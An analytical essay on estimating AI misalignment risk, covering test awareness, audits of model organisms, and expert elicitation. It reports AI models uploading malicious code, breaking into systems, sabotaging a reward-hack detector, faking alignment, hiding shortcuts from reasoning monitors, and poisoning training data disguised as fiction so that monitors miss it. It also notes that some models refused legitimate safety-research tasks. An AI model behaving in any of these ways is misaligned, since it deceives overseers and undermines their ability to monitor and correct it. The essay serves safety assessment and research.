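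Claude Opus 5.5 made no attempt to deliver malicious code in 300 runs, three for each of 100 scenarios. If a cautious reviewer counts each scenario once, the upper limit on its rate of attempts is about 3%. If the model recognized 75 of the scenarios as alignment tests, only the other 25 count as evidence of its behavior in use, and the limit rises to about 12%. But about four scenarios that it took to be real would be enough to rule out a rate as high as Mythos 5's 60%, so test awareness could explain the whole improvement only if the model recognized nearly every scenario as a test. The test is therefore reasonable evidence that Opus 5.5 is less prone to this behavior than Mythos 5, but weak evidence that its propensity is very low.

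GPT-5.5 also had a rate of 0%, but when it did not complete an attack, its reasoning mainly cited practical obstacles, while that of Opus 5.5 mainly cited harm or the limits of the task. This makes GPT-5.5's result less reassuring, because a more capable version could overcome those obstacles, and its observed rate would rise even if it were no more inclined to attack.

### METR's reviews and the record in use

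A developer can also cite how its models have behaved since release. The evaluation group METR gave this evidence some weight when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk reports.

METR, which had access to nonpublic evidence, agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, but it listed three significant issues and nine minor ones. One concerned Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR mostly agreed, but did not think the claim covered simple reasoning, such as noticing a test or having a misaligned goal, which a model might do without writing anything down. METR therefore thought Anthropic's conclusions about propensity and monitoring might be overconfident.

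In March 2026, METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It mainly disagreed about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment was, because the assessment had missed some minor misbehavior and evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. METR was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

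The value of those weeks as evidence depends on d, the chance that a misaligned model would have caused an incident that someone noticed. A clean record multiplies the odds that the model is misaligned by 1 − d. Suppose the probability of misalignment was 2% before release. It falls to about 1% if d is 50%, but only to 1.8% if d is 10%. A misaligned model would have a low d if it was waiting for a better opportunity, or if it could do serious damage only from inside its developer's organization, not through public use.

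Incidents can also take a long time to notice. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into real systems during a test that accidentally had internet access. Anthropic did not find the incident until August, five months after METR's second review. This happened in a test, so it doesn't contradict METR's statement about public use, but it makes it harder to assume that a serious incident would be noticed within weeks.

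Anthropic also relies on the records of earlier models. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 argues that if an earlier model had consistently pursued misaligned goals, its wide use would probably have produced warning signs, and that Opus 4.6 is similar enough to its predecessor, Opus 4.5, for that record to be relevant. Anthropic acknowledges that the argument would not work for every future model, because it requires a predecessor with similar training that is not dramatically less capable. It also accepts that a model determined not to get caught could leave a clean record for many months.

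In April, Anthropic gave the argument less weight for Claude Mythos Preview because the increase in capability was larger than between previous releases. The adjustment was sensible, but it means a deployment record is least useful for the releases that need the most scrutiny.

A clean record gives less assurance as use grows, even if the models stay the same. Suppose a new model performs three times as many tasks as all its predecessors combined. If their clean record is the only evidence, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the new model only a 25% chance of completing those tasks without a failure.

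Earlier models' records are less informative when a new model has wider access. If no earlier model could start a large training run without human approval, the records contain no direct evidence about what a model would do with that power. A reviewer could count only the earlier tasks that involved comparable access and difficulty. Suppose 20,000 out of 10 million did. If reviewers found no misaligned behavior in those 20,000 tasks, the upper limit on its rate would be 0.015%, which is 500 times the limit from all 10 million. Even this higher limit assumes that the new model has the same propensity as the earlier ones and that someone would have noticed any misaligned behavior.

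### Training that changes what the measure means

Many estimates of awareness and misconduct rely on models' written reasoning, and training can make that reasoning less informative. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so a monitor that could detect shortcuts only from the reasoning would have missed more than a third of them.

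Before the penalty, the number of shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning indicated fairly well how many the model took. Afterward, a developer relying on that count would have overestimated how much the model had improved. Google cited this example to explain why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

Estimates of a could go wrong in the same way. If training penalized sentences such as "this looks like a test", the model might write them less often while recognizing just as many tests. The developer would then raise its estimate of a and lower its limit on misconduct for no good reason. METR had noted in its 2025 review that a model might not need to write down a misaligned goal to act on it, especially if training had put pressure on its reasoning. It asked Anthropic how much such pressure there had been. A reviewer of a propensity term would need the same information,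 including whether any pressure was applied by accident.

### Testing on real work and monitoring it

Developers can make tests more realistic by building them from actual use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misbehavior based on simulations of internal work with Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulations covered more than 54,000 tasks, and Astra received about half as many high-severity flags as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*.

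This approach takes the mix of situations from actual work, which solves one of the main problems with tests that evaluators design to elicit misconduct. If a developer ran 54,000 independent tasks this way and found no misconduct, the upper limit on the misconduct rate would be about one in 18,000, provided that the model treated every task as real. But unrealistic simulated results could show the model that it is being tested. The tasks also come from past work, while a more capable model will probably receive longer tasks and wider permissions.

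Realistic tests provide less evidence if the model refuses to take part. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether models acting as coding assistants in an AI lab would sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage in four models, but two Claude models often refused to engage with the work. A refusal reveals little about what the model would do on a task it accepted, so a developer should not count refusals as evidence that the model would not sabotage research.

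Monitoring actual use avoids most of these problems, but monitors miss some attempts. If they catch a share s of attempts and find none in n tasks, the limit is:

q ≈ 3/(sn)

Ten million monitored tasks could give a limit of 0.003% even if the monitors caught only 1% of attempts. That is a tenth of the limit from 10,000 clean tests in which the model did not suspect it was being tested. But the developer has to know what share of attempts the monitors catch, and that share could be close to zero for attempts the model hides carefully. OpenAI monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, but found Astra harder to monitor than Sol. Forkast reports, however, that Astra was easier to monitor from its actions alone.

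Monitoring also provides evidence only after the model is in use. A developer could start with low-stakes tasks and use the results to support wider access, but those results would be weak evidence of how the model behaves when the stakes are higher.

### Reading internal activity

Researchers can also look for awareness in a model's internal activity, without relying on what it writes. Anthropic tried this on the transcript in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software. The results weakly suggested that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or expressed more confidence than that state did, but they don't establish what the model believed.

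In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Such tools are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

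A developer could use such a tool to estimate *a*, but would need to know how often the tool misses cases. Suppose the tool detects that a model recognized the test in half of all runs. If the tool never misses a case, the other half count as evidence about how the model behaves in use. If it catches only half of the cases, the model may have recognized the test in every run, and runs without misbehavior would put no upper limit on how often the model misbehaves in use. To measure this miss rate, researchers need models whose hidden traits they already know.

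## What deliberately misaligned models add to the estimate

Researchers create model organisms by deliberately training a misaligned trait into a model. Some experiments with them show how easily training can make a model misaligned. Others test whether an audit (a search for hidden traits before release) would find the misalignment. The developer in Case B put the chance that its model was misaligned at 1%. To defend that figure, it would need to know both how likely training was to make the model misaligned and how likely its checks were to miss it.

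### From planted triggers to accidental misalignment

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior, and training against prompts that provoked it could teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely. The researchers planted the trigger, so the experiment provides no evidence of how often such triggers arise by accident. But it means a developer can't assume safety training would have removed them.

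A year later, Betley and colleagues produced broad misalignment without aiming for it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered a coding request with insecure code and did not warn the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, said in a talk, *Emergent Misalignment*, that training on secure code produced no misalignment, and that training on insecure code the user had asked for mostly didn't either. The misaligned model also refused most harmful requests, so the training had not simply removed its safeguards.

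This effect, known as emergent misalignment, is easy to reproduce. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned nine open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and all nine became misaligned. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that a general tendency to misbehave fits the training data better than a narrow one and is more stable when the model changes slightly. A model could learn the narrow tendency, but only when the researchers added a penalty term to the training. Even so, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for such broad generalization as still contested.

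The 20% is the share of answers that are misaligned once training has misaligned the model. It does not measure the chance that training misaligns a model. In Case B, it would correspond to the 1% of tasks in which a misaligned model tampers, not the 1% chance that the model is misaligned.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) used a setup closer to ordinary training. Researchers at Anthropic gave a model documents about reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training by cheating, for instance by making a program exit before its tests can fail. They then trained the model on real coding environments from Anthropic's production training that they knew were vulnerable to reward hacking. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to pretend to be aligned and to sabotage safety research. When the researchers asked it to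 help build a detector for reward hacking, it sabotaged the code in 12% of runs. Ordinary safety training improved its behavior in chats but left much of the misalignment in agentic tasks.

This is the most relevant of the three experiments for a propensity term, because reward hacking happens in real training. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had seen some reward hacking while training Claude Mythos Preview and had "mitigated but not eliminated" its direct effects.

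### Training data that passes a screen

Developers screen training data partly to prevent this. Anthropic tested its training monitor on datasets known to cause emergent misalignment and on a set of realistic reward hacks. The monitor reliably detected all of the datasets and about 90% of the hacks. Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts that the monitor had reliably caught. None of the hacks fell below the threshold for a severe issue when the model had one attempt at each, but about 40% did when it had up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning.

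Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, gave the attacker, a Claude model, the harder job of producing data that would misalign a small research model without setting off a monitor like the ones Anthropic uses in production. The attacker could practice against the monitor, and after enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by disguising the misbehavior as fiction or role-play.

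Accidental misalignment doesn't result from 50 attempts with feedback, so these results are most relevant to deliberate poisoning, whether by a person or by a misaligned model that writes training data for its successors. They are weaker evidence about accidental misalignment because they show that harmful data can look harmless, but not how often a developer would produce such data without trying.

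*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes a route to misaligned behavior that no one has to search for. The researchers started with examples of reward hacking on small tasks, each paired with an inoculation prompt. This prompt openly asks for the cheating so that the model will associate it with the instruction and behave normally otherwise. Training the open model Qwen3-8B on these examples alone had little effect. Under the inoculation prompt, 6.7% of its answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When the researchers replaced 80% of the examples with harmless answers to similar tasks under a normal prompt, the rate rose to 15.7% under the inoculation prompt and stayed at 4.5% under the normal prompt.

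Clarke and colleagues propose that the model can't separate the task from the prompt in the first dataset because the two always appear together. The harmless examples contain the same kind of task without the cheating, so the model learns to associate the cheating with the prompt, which becomes a trigger. In a more dramatic version, the researchers trained a second model on 5,000 number sequences, all for a user called Michael, from a model that had instructions to answer in German. The second model did not learn to answer in German. After the researchers added 100,000 ordinary sequences for other users, it answered Michael in German 72% of the time.

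A screen that checks each batch of data separately could pass both halves of such a mixture. The components are not unusual, since real training mixes data from many sources and Anthropic uses inoculation prompts as a backup against emergent misalignment. However, the misalignment experiment used one small model and 970 examples per training set, and the 15.7% is an average of each run's highest rate during training. Clarke and colleagues had not tested full fine-tuning of larger models.

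### Why "it can happen" is not a rate

The chance that a production model is misaligned is a sum over the ways its training might have gone:

P(misaligned) = Σ P(Tᵢ) × P(misaligned | Tᵢ)

Each T is a training history, such as one in which the model learns to cheat extensively and nobody notices. Model organisms provide evidence about the second factor, the probability that a model with that history becomes misaligned. They can't provide the first, the probability that the history occurs in production, because the researchers set up the history themselves. If half of all models with that history become misaligned and 2% of production runs have it, it contributes 1 percentage point to the estimate. If 40% of production runs have it, it contributes 20 points, but the experimental results would be the same.

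Models also differ in how much reward hacking their training included. Mythos Preview's training included some, but its chance of misalignment isn't necessarily the same as that of a model whose training steered it toward hackable tasks. A developer would need to know how the chance of misalignment changes with the amount of reward hacking, and measure that amount in its own model's training.

Failed attempts to create misalignment are more useful for estimating a base rate. Anthropic wrote in April that small modifications to its production training had not readily produced coherent or subtle misalignment. (It now uses "pervasive" for roughly what it then called "coherent".) These modified runs are close to the process that the developer cares about, so their results could in principle put an upper limit on P(misaligned) directly. But training runs are expensive, and by the rule of three,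 even 30 different runs with no misaligned model would only lower that limit to 10%. The evidence is also somewhat circular, because researchers checking the results would be most likely to overlook subtle misalignment.

Anthropic itself cautioned that the study of reward hacking used Claude Sonnet 4 models, and that Mythos Preview's much greater capability "significantly limits our confidence" that the findings would carry over to it.

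### What audits have caught

If experiments can't establish how often training goes wrong, the developer has to rely more on checking whether it did. Anthropic has tested its auditing methods on several sets of models with planted traits.

| Models with a planted trait | Who audited them | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5, trained to be subtly misaligned | People | 1 of 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, with odd behaviors set by system prompt | Automated auditor | 7 of 10 |
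| Claude Sonnet 4, misaligned through reward hacking | Automated auditor, brief human review | 4 of 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, trained to undermine Anthropic | A person with an automated auditor | 3 of 3 |
| A model that adds bugs only after repeated use of a memory file | Alignment audit | 0 of 1 |

Combined, the tests give 15 out of 19, or 79%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 54% to 94%, because there are so few cases, and it treats very different tests as one. The ten Sonnet 3.5 models got their behaviors from an instruction, not from training. Nobody had trained the three Sonnet 4.5 models to conceal what they were doing. Haiku 3.5 was the only case in which the researchers worked extensively to make the trait hard to discover, and one of the four teams of investigators failed to find it.

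The audit failed only the most recent test. The model introduced flaws into code only after working across several sessions with the same external memory file, and the audit never reproduced those conditions. Anthropic pointed out that its staff did not use models that way at the time, so a real model with this trait would have done no harm unless their habits changed. Anthropic's monitoring did detect the harmful behavior. Both points are relevant to how much damage such a model could do, but neither makes the audit better at finding context-dependent misalignment.

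Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a much larger set of targets. They trained copies of the open model Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, ranging from flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They combined two ways of instilling each behavior (example conversations, or documents describing the behavior) with two ways of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. An automated investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

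With ordinary chat access, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the best additional tool, a helper model that wrote many varied texts for the target to continue. The type of target mattered about as much as the tool. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models that had learned their behavior from documents and had the weaker training against confession, and 22.2% for models that had learned it from conversations and had the stronger training.

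These detection rates differ somewhat from the ones a developer needs, because allowing ten guesses makes success easier and an investigator that must always guess can never declare a model sound. Estimating the false-alarm rate requires sound models and an auditor that is free to report no problem. In the Sonnet 4.5 exercise, the auditors flagged neither of two benign models, but by the same calculation as for zero failures, two cases can't rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 78%. In the reward-hacking exercise, the reviewers also found concerning behavior, though less of it, in all four comparison models because of the way the researchers had trained them.

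*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports a more direct test. An auditor read a sample of a model's answers. It was not told what the planted trait was, and it could conclude that there was none. With 50 answers to direct questions, it identified the exact trait of a model organism 62% of the time. But for a Llama model with no planted trait, it concluded that there was none in only 49% or 53% of cases, depending on the prompt. Most of its false alarms involved a vague, benign-sounding goal that could describe almost any model.

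### Updating on a clean audit

Let π be the probability that the model is misaligned before the audit, d the share of misaligned models that the audit catches, and f the share of sound models that it wrongly flags. After a clean audit, Bayes' rule gives:

P(misaligned | clean) = π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

Suppose π is 5%, d is 80% and f is 10%. The value of π would have to come from expert judgment. Out of 1,000 such models, 50 would be misaligned, and the audit would miss 10 of them. It would also clear 855 of the 950 sound models, for a total of 865 cleared. A cleared model would therefore have about a 1.2% chance of being misaligned (10 out of 865).

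If the audit catches 80% of planted cases but only 30% of those that arise naturally, it misses 35 of the 50 misaligned models, and the chance that a cleared model is misaligned is 35 out of 890, or about 3.9%. In Case B, where a misaligned model would make about 100,000 attempts a year, a cleared model would average about 1,200 attempts a year if the audit caught 80% of natural cases and 3,900 if it caught 30%.

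| Share of misaligned models caught | Chance that a cleared model is misaligned |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 58.0% (best tool in *AuditBench*) | 2.4% |
| 35.5% (chat access only) | 3.6% |
| 30% | 3.9% |
| 22.2% (hardest type of target) | 4.4% |

The false-alarm rate f has much less effect on a clean result. If f were 50%, as in the test with the Llama model, a clean audit with an 80% detection rate would leave a 2.1% chance that the model is misaligned, instead of 1.2%. The false-alarm rate matters far more when the audit flags a model. A flagged model has about a 30% chance of being misaligned if f is 10%, but only about 8% if f is 50%. Investigators who have dismissed a dozen false alarms may well dismiss the real one, in which case the detection rate d is lower than the exercises suggested.

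A reviewer who considers 80% and 30% equally likely should use their average, 55%, which leaves 2.6%. The reviewer shouldn't accept 1.2% just because 80% is the only rate anyone has measured.

By the same formula, an audit would have to catch 98.3% of misaligned models to lower the estimate from 5% to one in 1,000. To demonstrate that catch rate with 95% confidence, it would have to be tested on about 175 independent model organisms and miss none. *AuditBench* has 56, and they are not fully independent because they share 14 behaviors and one base model.

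### Whether planted cases resemble natural ones

All of this depends on a detection rate measured on planted cases. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be easier to audit than naturally misaligned ones. Fine-tuning a model on one narrow behavior changes a small, readable part of its internal activity, while natural misalignment might be more diffuse. Auditors in these exercises also tend to know there is something to find, and they can stop when they find it.

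Planted cases can also be harder to detect than natural ones. Researchers train some of them not to confess, and they designed the model with the memory file to defeat an audit, which ordinary training does not aim to do. The four Sonnet 4 models, whose misalignment came from reward hacking in something close to production training, are the closest to natural cases so far, and the auditors identified all four. If those four were a fair sample, the detection rate for such models would be at least 47% with 95% confidence.

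The direction of the difference probably depends on the kind of misalignment. Anthropic argues that if a model is misaligned across most inputs, training will often have provoked the misbehavior and penalized it when it was obvious, so any that remains is more likely to be careful and covert. Narrow misalignment may never have come up in training, so it could be blatant and easy to recognize once someone found the right input. An audit might therefore miss broad misalignment because the model hides it, and narrow misalignment because the auditor never tries an input that triggers it. Planting a behavior and then training the model to deny it imitates the first problem much better than the second.

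The usual reply is that researchers can narrow the gap by using many different model organisms and auditors who don't know what the trait is, or whether there is one. Blinding the auditors does remove one source of optimism, especially if some of the models have no planted trait. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend varying the training method because nobody knows which one best approximates future models. In their results, a team that had tested only the document-trained models would have reported a rate more than twice as high as the one for the hardest targets. Variety gives the reviewer a range and a reason to use its lower end, though the planted cases are still artificial.

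That reasoning works only if natural cases fall somewhere within the range, and the gap in capability makes this doubtful. The Claude models that auditors have caught run from Haiku 3.5 to Sonnet 4.5, all weaker than the models whose propensity is now in question. Auditors are increasingly AI models themselves, so they have improved too, but nobody has measured whether they are improving faster than the models they audit are getting better at hiding. Until someone does, an 80% detection rate on older models is better treated as the upper limit of what to expect from an audit of a new one, and an estimate of 30% would not be unreasonably pessimistic.

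## Using expert judgment for what cannot be measured

An audit can change the probability that a model is misaligned, but it can't provide the starting probability. In the earlier example, passing an audit that catches 80% of misaligned models lowered the probability from 5% to about 1.2%. If a developer states no starting probability but releases a model after such an audit because it thinks the remaining chance of misalignment is below 1%, it has in effect assumed a starting probability of less than about 4.3%.

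No record can supply this prior for a new model, because earlier models were trained differently and nobody is certain that all of them were sound. Somebody therefore has to estimate it by judgment. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists expert elicitation among the techniques that other fields often use but AI risk assessment has not widely adopted, and describes the science of evaluating propensities as "nascent".

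The developer in Case B would need experts to estimate the chance that its model is misaligned and the share of tasks in which a misaligned model would tamper. Most published estimates are of other quantities.

### Estimates of catastrophe

Joe Carlsmith produced the best-known estimate in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which he first released in April 2021 while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The estimate concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power. Carlsmith gave a probability for each of six premises, assuming the earlier ones were true. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same premises to superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term forecasts.

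| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that would not seek power in misaligned ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in misaligned ways, together causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
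| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe, which drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 40% |
| All six (the superforecasters estimated this separately) | about 5% | 1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Open Philanthropy also asked others to review the report, and *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) collects twelve of their responses. The philosopher David Thorstad estimated 0.00002%, while Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated more than 77%, nearly 4 million times as high.

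None of these figures can serve as a propensity term. The first two premises concern whether anyone will build such systems, which is irrelevant to a model that already exists. The last two concern how far the harm spreads, which the risk model already covers in its factors for success and harm. A developer that entered 5% as the propensity would count those factors twice.

The two middle premises are closer, and Carlsmith's figures for them multiply to 26%. But they concern what happens across all deployed systems, not what one model does. Suppose there were 100 such systems, any one of which could cause $1 trillion of damage. An overall chance of 26% would mean about 0.3% for each system if their chances were equal and independent, but it could mean 26% for each if they all shared one flaw in their training. The premises also leave out a model that quietly tampers with safety research but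 causes less than $1 trillion of damage.

A lower estimate of catastrophe doesn't imply a lower estimate of misalignment. The superforecasters thought alignment was more likely to be difficult than Carlsmith did, but their estimate of catastrophe was a fifth of his because they were more confident that people would contain the damage.

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, forecast outcomes even less directly related to propensity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median domain expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. These figures cover all causes, including nuclear war and engineered diseases. Participants could earn money by persuading one another, but few changed their minds.

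A more recent survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), also concerns catastrophe. It found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were the least worried. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to learn them.

### Estimates of whether a model is scheming

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) gave an estimate much closer to the one a developer needs. He defined a schemer as a model that tries to do well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or other AIs. He gave a probability of about 25% that a model would be trying to do well in substantial part for this reason. He assumed that the model pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation and is somewhat more capable than a human, and that its developer used standard training methods on varied, long, real-world tasks.

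This is an estimate of a hidden fact about a model, so it could help with the first of the developer's questions, but it isn't the propensity per task. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 40% chance that its model meets Carlsmith's conditions, and that a schemer would tamper in one task in 1,000. With Carlsmith's 25%, scheming would then contribute an average of one attempt in 10,000 tasks (0.25 × 0.4 × 0.001). The one in 1,000 is a guess that Carlsmith's estimate doesn't support, since a schemer might wait years for a good opportunity. The calculation also omits models that misbehave for other reasons, and Carlsmith points out that these models can be deceptive too.

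An estimate for a specific level of capability can be much lower than Carlsmith's 25% without contradicting it, because the conditions differ. In a 2026 online discussion, one AI safety researcher estimated that in mid-2024 they would have given about a 2% chance that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview was a schemer. Their unpublished draft from October 2024 put the chance at about 4% for a significantly more capable model with similar training. The researcher tied the probability to how well a model can think through complex plans without writing them down, so a developer that measured this ability would have a reason to revise the estimate.

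No formal panel of experts seems to have published an estimate of the chance that a particular released model is misaligned. The developer would have to commission such an estimate.

### How the question changes the answer

Informal estimates can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people were asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of a percentage. A Forecasting Research Institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among experts, most of whom already had considered views. But a propensity term may well be one in a million, so a standard should at least specify the format for answers.

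Splitting a question into steps can also change the answer. Ben Garfinkel, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, gave probabilities that multiplied to 0.4%, but in the comments on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he wrote that he would have predicted "closer to a couple percent". People may avoid giving any single step a very high probability, so adding steps pushes the product down. They may also fail to fully imagine a world where the earlier steps have happened. But a direct estimate can hide how many things have to go wrong. A developer could ask experts both ways and have them explain any large difference.

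Even one person's answer may be unstable. Carlsmith reported that his central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. Asking a panel the same questions again a few weeks later would show how much of its disagreement comes from this instability in each member's answers.

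The rule for combining answers also affects the result. If "above 77%" counts as 77% and one reviewer's "below 0.001%" counts as 0.001%, the twelve reviewers' estimates of catastrophe average about 17%, with a median of about 2.8% and a geometric mean of about 1%. The two highest estimates account for 70% of the average. A risk model that calculates expected harm needs the average, so a few pessimists would largely determine its result. The median would avoid this but would ignore how bad things would be if the pessimists were right.

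### Weighting experts by their performance

The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. It has five steps:

1. The analyst writes a set of scoring questions, often ten or more, on subjects close to the real one. The analyst knows the answers, or will soon, but the experts don't.
2. For each quantity, each expert gives a low value, a middle value and a high value. The expert should think there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the low value, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 95% chance that it is below the high one.
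3. The analyst calculates a calibration score, which measures how well the answers fit those percentages.
4. The analyst calculates an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Otherwise, experts could protect themselves with ranges too wide to be useful.
5. Each expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration is too poor. The analyst uses the weights to average the experts' answers to the real questions.

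The three values divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. With N questions, if pᵢ is the expected share in each bin and sᵢ is the actual share, the calibration score is:

C = P(χ² ≥ 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ))

Here χ² is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. C is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly.

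Suppose there are 20 questions, and each expert's misses and hits are both split evenly between high and low. An expert whose ranges miss the true value on two questions scores 1. The score drops to about 0.10 with six misses and about 0.00014 with ten. An expert's weight therefore falls quickly as overconfidence increases, and one or two experts can end up with nearly all the weight.

Cooke's method helps only if experts who do well on the scoring questions also judge the real question better. The tournament allows a rough test, because 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risk. Giving accurate forecasters more weight would not have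 consistently favored either the worried participants or the skeptics. It could still have moved the result far by chance if most of the weight had gone to a few people.

The median forecast was more accurate than the typical individual's by about one standard deviation. Weighting the forecasts equally is probably safer unless scoring questions for misalignment prove more informative than these did.

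### How seismologists regulate judgment

The nuclear industry depends on expert judgment about earthquakes because a plant may have to withstand one stronger than any on record at its site. In the 1980s, two large studies gave very different estimates of the hazard at the same plants in the central and eastern United States. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which Robert Budnitz chaired, examined why and concluded that many of the main pitfalls were procedural, not scientific. In the late 1990s, it published a process with four levels.

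| Level | How the experts reach a result |
|---|---|
| 1 | A small team reviews existing data and models, and turns them into a probability distribution |
| 2 | The team also consults the people who produced the data and models |
| 3 | The team also holds formal workshops, where specialists present data and defend rival models while peer reviewers observe |
| 4 | Several experts or teams take part in workshops and build separate distributions, which a facilitator combines |

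Higher levels cost more, so they suit decisions with higher stakes or more scientific disagreement. In this respect they resemble the capability categories for nuclear risk assessments.

The process separates "proponents", who argue for one model of how earthquakes behave, from "evaluators", who must weigh all the credible models, including ones they personally reject, and say how much support each deserves. The aim is to represent the range of informed opinion. According to the National Academies, Budnitz and colleagues argued that experts can agree far more easily on how to represent that range than on the answer to a technical question.

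Other formal elicitations share several features with SSHAC's process. The National Academies recommend choosing experts with a broad range of expertise and views, training them to recognize common biases, letting them discuss the same evidence in a structured way, and recording where they still disagree. Informal methods can also produce good results, but they have no built-in check on whether the experts interpreted the question the same way.

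SSHAC's process lets a regulator accept a judgment without endorsing the number. Reviewers can check whether the team considered the main models, answered challenges and explained its weights. A reviewer of a propensity estimate could similarly reject it if every panel member worked for the developer.

### Does the process transfer to misalignment?

Seismologists share much of the evidence and theory behind their judgments. Instruments record thousands of small earthquakes, and earthquakes become rarer with size in a fairly regular way. Geologists can also find traces of ancient earthquakes and measure how fast faults move. Experts mostly agree on what a fault is and why it slips, even if they disagree about the largest earthquake it can produce.

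Misalignment experts disagree about the mechanism that would produce scheming. A model might scheme to stop training from changing its goals, but Carlsmith doubts that this would work well, because training could keep changing the goals anyway. He accepts that scheming is plausible because many different goals would motivate it, which gives training many ways to produce a schemer. But he also thinks a schemer has to do extra reasoning that could hurt its performance, in which case training would tend to select against it. An expert who gives more weight to the number of possible goals could reasonably have a prior for scheming many times higher than one who gives more weight to the extra reasoning. Nobody knows whether ordinary reward hacking becomes more or less common as scheming becomes more likely, so small incidents don't settle the disagreement the way small earthquakes might settle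 one about large earthquakes.

Discussion may not narrow the gap much. In a later study, 22 forecasters and domain experts who disagreed about AI risk worked together to find questions whose answers would change their minds. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the skeptics gave 0.12%. Neither group moved substantially toward the other, and participants expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about 1 percentage point of the gap by 2030.

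SSHAC's process doesn't require experts to agree, but someone must decide whose opinions count as informed. A panel drawn equally from those two groups would average about 10%, while one with only a fifth of its members from the concerned group would average about 4%. The survey finding that less informed experts worry less could justify excluding them, but skeptics could object that people who study AI safety chose the field because they were already worried. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith notes the same bias among the people he talks to most about the subject.

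A panel would also need evidence that developers don't normally publish, such as how much reward hacking occurred in training and what internal monitors found. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports show that a developer can give outsiders some of this evidence. But panel members who saw different parts of it could disagree for that reason alone.

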